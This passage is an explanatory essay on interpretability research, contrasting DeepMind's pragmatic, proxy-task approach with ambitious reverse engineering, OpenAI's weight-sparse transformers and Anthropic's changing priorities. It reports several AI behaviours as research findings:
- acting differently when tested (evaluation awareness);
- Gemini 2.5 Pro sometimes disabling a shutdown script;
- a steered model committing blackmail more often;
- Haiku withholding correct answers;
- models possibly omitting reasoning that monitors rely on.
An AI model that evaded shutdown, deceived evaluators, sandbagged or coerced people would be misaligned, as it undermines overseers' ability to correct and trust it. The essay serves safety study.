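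Their new method starts from a larger goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards that goal. They might take a model that behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering, and develop new ones only if those fail. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but should stop after about two weeks and look for a task that confirms what they found.

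The team gave two kinds of reason. Models had become more interesting to study, because they now showed behaviour such as evaluation awareness that researchers had previously only predicted. The team was also disappointed with the progress of reverse engineering, its own included, and named several obstacles:

- Dictionaries still reconstructed activations with a significant error, which showed no sign of disappearing. Larger dictionaries found new concepts in what had been the error, so it was not just noise.
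- Models compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to tell from such experiments what the part does.
- Modern models work through long chains of reasoning, conversations and software tools, so there is far more computation to explain.
- Models designed to be easier to interpret showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for leading companies to use.

The team had also learned from its work on sparse autoencoders to distrust its own measures of progress. For the first half of 2024 it worked on making reconstructions more accurate and sparse, and learned little about whether the dictionaries were useful. It learned much more from testing them against simpler methods.

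Its main example of the new approach was Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts. The next day, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless by comparison. The example shows that a simple tool can help with a real audit. But Nanda and colleagues overstate it when they write that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, because evaluation awareness could not account for the whole improvement over Sonnet 4.

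In a second example, the researchers studied a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and a message warned that the model would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied.

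The test was quick and convincing, but it relied on the model writing down its confusion. A year later, Lindsey worried that models may increasingly leave such reasoning out. If they do, researchers who start with the simplest method would have to examine the model's internals sooner.

### What had failed and what could wait

The two teams explain their changes differently. Nanda and colleagues say that progress in reverse engineering had been disappointing, and that dictionary learning had brought it only somewhat closer to its goal, if at all. They still considered sparse autoencoders good for discovering unexpected things, though they thought the method had received too much investment. They also thought that ambitious reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several, and that it might still work given more time.

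The reasons Lindsey puts first concern what safety work now needs from interpretability, not what decomposition failed to deliver. On this account, full understanding has become less urgent. But Anthropic's own papers on dictionaries and attribution graphs had documented much the same obstacles as DeepMind's list. If full decomposition had been close to success, the growing need for interpretability would have been a reason to finish it. The pressure of current incidents and slow progress on full decomposition probably both contributed to the change.

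The teams also view proxy tasks differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The work on Sonnet 4.5, DeepMind's favourite example of research guided by a proxy task, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model committed blackmail more often.

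### The case for open-ended research

That history fits an objection one commenter made to DeepMind's post. The commenter thought that asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will have an impact, preferably within ten years, steers them away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they worked out the theories. The commenter also feared that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the central problem and was settling for small improvements.

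Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Nanda and colleagues conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wanted some of the field to pursue it. But they expected too many people to choose it anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a funding decision because people remember them for succeeding, and many equally curious people may have spent years on ideas that led nowhere. But the objection is right that short deadlines have a real drawback. A two-week limit would have ended the study of curve detectors long before anyone rebuilt the circuit by hand.

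*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that measuring both understanding and practical results doesn't work, because researchers end up pursuing whichever has a numerical score. DeepMind's team recognised part of this danger, warning that a lie detector could score well by catching only models that write "I should lie now" while missing strategic deception. It also noted that a proxy task can test understanding directly, as the game with the hidden goal did, but acknowledged that some solutions to that game amounted to searching for suspicious documents.

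Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a personal reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Researchers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to predict when it will fail on a new kind of model.

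Gao disagreed that the ambitious programme lacks good measures of progress. For example, researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its description, then check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero under the strictest tests Gao could think of. Gao saw this as room for progress, though it also shows how far the field is from its goal. Gao also admitted that full understanding might be impossible.

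A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal was coherent. The commenter argued that a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model to answer a single question with certainty. They also asked why work that settles for less than certainty should not be called pragmatic. Another commenter defended the ambitious version, arguing that when developers repeatedly optimise against a warning signal, they tend to get models whose problems no longer trigger it, whereas a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause.

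### OpenAI's models with few connections

Gao's optimism rested partly on new results. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) had trained small models to be easier to understand from the start, as Anthropic had tried to do in 2022. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many of them.

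The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it while everything else stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

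One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron fires on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

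| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Circuit's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat (correct) |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested (correct) |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Flat (wrong) |

The researchers predicted from this mechanism that long lists would fool the model, and they did. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. Advocates of reverse engineering hope for results like this, where an explanation of the weights leads researchers to a failure they can then confirm from behaviour.

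This is still far from an audit of Claude. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Making the models sparser also made them less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models to be extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

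As a remedy, they propose training a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. The sparse model could serve as a readable substitute for the ordinary one. The first results are preliminary, and the approach has the same difficulty as Anthropic's replacement models, since an explanation of the substitute applies to the original only to the extent that the two match.

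*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The method could therefore help with ordinary models only after someone finds a better way to divide up their weights.

### Who still pursues full decomposition

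Several groups are still pursuing ambitious interpretability. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) continues the search for readable circuits, and cites OpenAI's sparse models and Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the whole effort. Gao also pointed to methods that split up a model's weights instead of its activations, and to mathematical theories of how models learn. In December 2025, Gao still counted Anthropic's circuit tracing among the ambitious approaches, as one that gave up some rigour to work on leading models.

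Goodfire is the most optimistic, and says in *On optimism for interpretability* that it believes people can engineer leading AI systems to be understandable. The company has a commercial interest in that belief, but its 2026 results on readable neurons support the belief somewhat. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found the work well thought through but noted that nobody knows whether it applies to companies' models with unpublished designs. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026).

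It is hard to tell how many people work on each approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues thought that most of the field still preferred curiosity-driven basic science, but they were unsure how much of it aimed at full reverse engineering.

### A retreat or a first return?

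Anthropic's shift looks like a retreat from its original goals. In 2023 Olah described the team's research as laying a foundation, with superposition as the obstacle to overcome before the larger goals. The team has since changed its priorities without overcoming superposition. Its publications have changed too. In November 2025 it was tracing, through individual features and attention heads, how Haiku withheld correct answers. The only new item in its October 2026 update was a better lens for reading activations. Two updates are a small sample, and the team was still using dictionary features in mid-2026. But neither a lens nor a natural language autoencoder would produce the complete list of features that Olah hoped to search for signs of danger.

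The shift can also be seen as the first practical benefit of the bet. Anthropic writes on its website that it increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. Interpretability helped its researchers trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data, and find problems in the training of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had always meant to follow the most promising work, so a change of plan does not in itself mean that the bet failed.

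How much of this return to credit to the original bet depends on which tools produced it. Dictionary features and attribution graphs came directly from the effort to decompose models, and they contributed to the investigations of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But the most effective direction for Sonnet 4.5 did not come from a dictionary, and the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders do not need one. Anthropic might have developed these tools without trying to reverse engineer a whole model, although the people who built them had learned many of their skills from that effort.

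The evidence therefore suggests that the teams retreated from full understanding but achieved some practical use. Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap this retreat leaves. They can look for a complete decomposition in small or open models, but if they find one, Anthropic will have to test whether it works on Claude.
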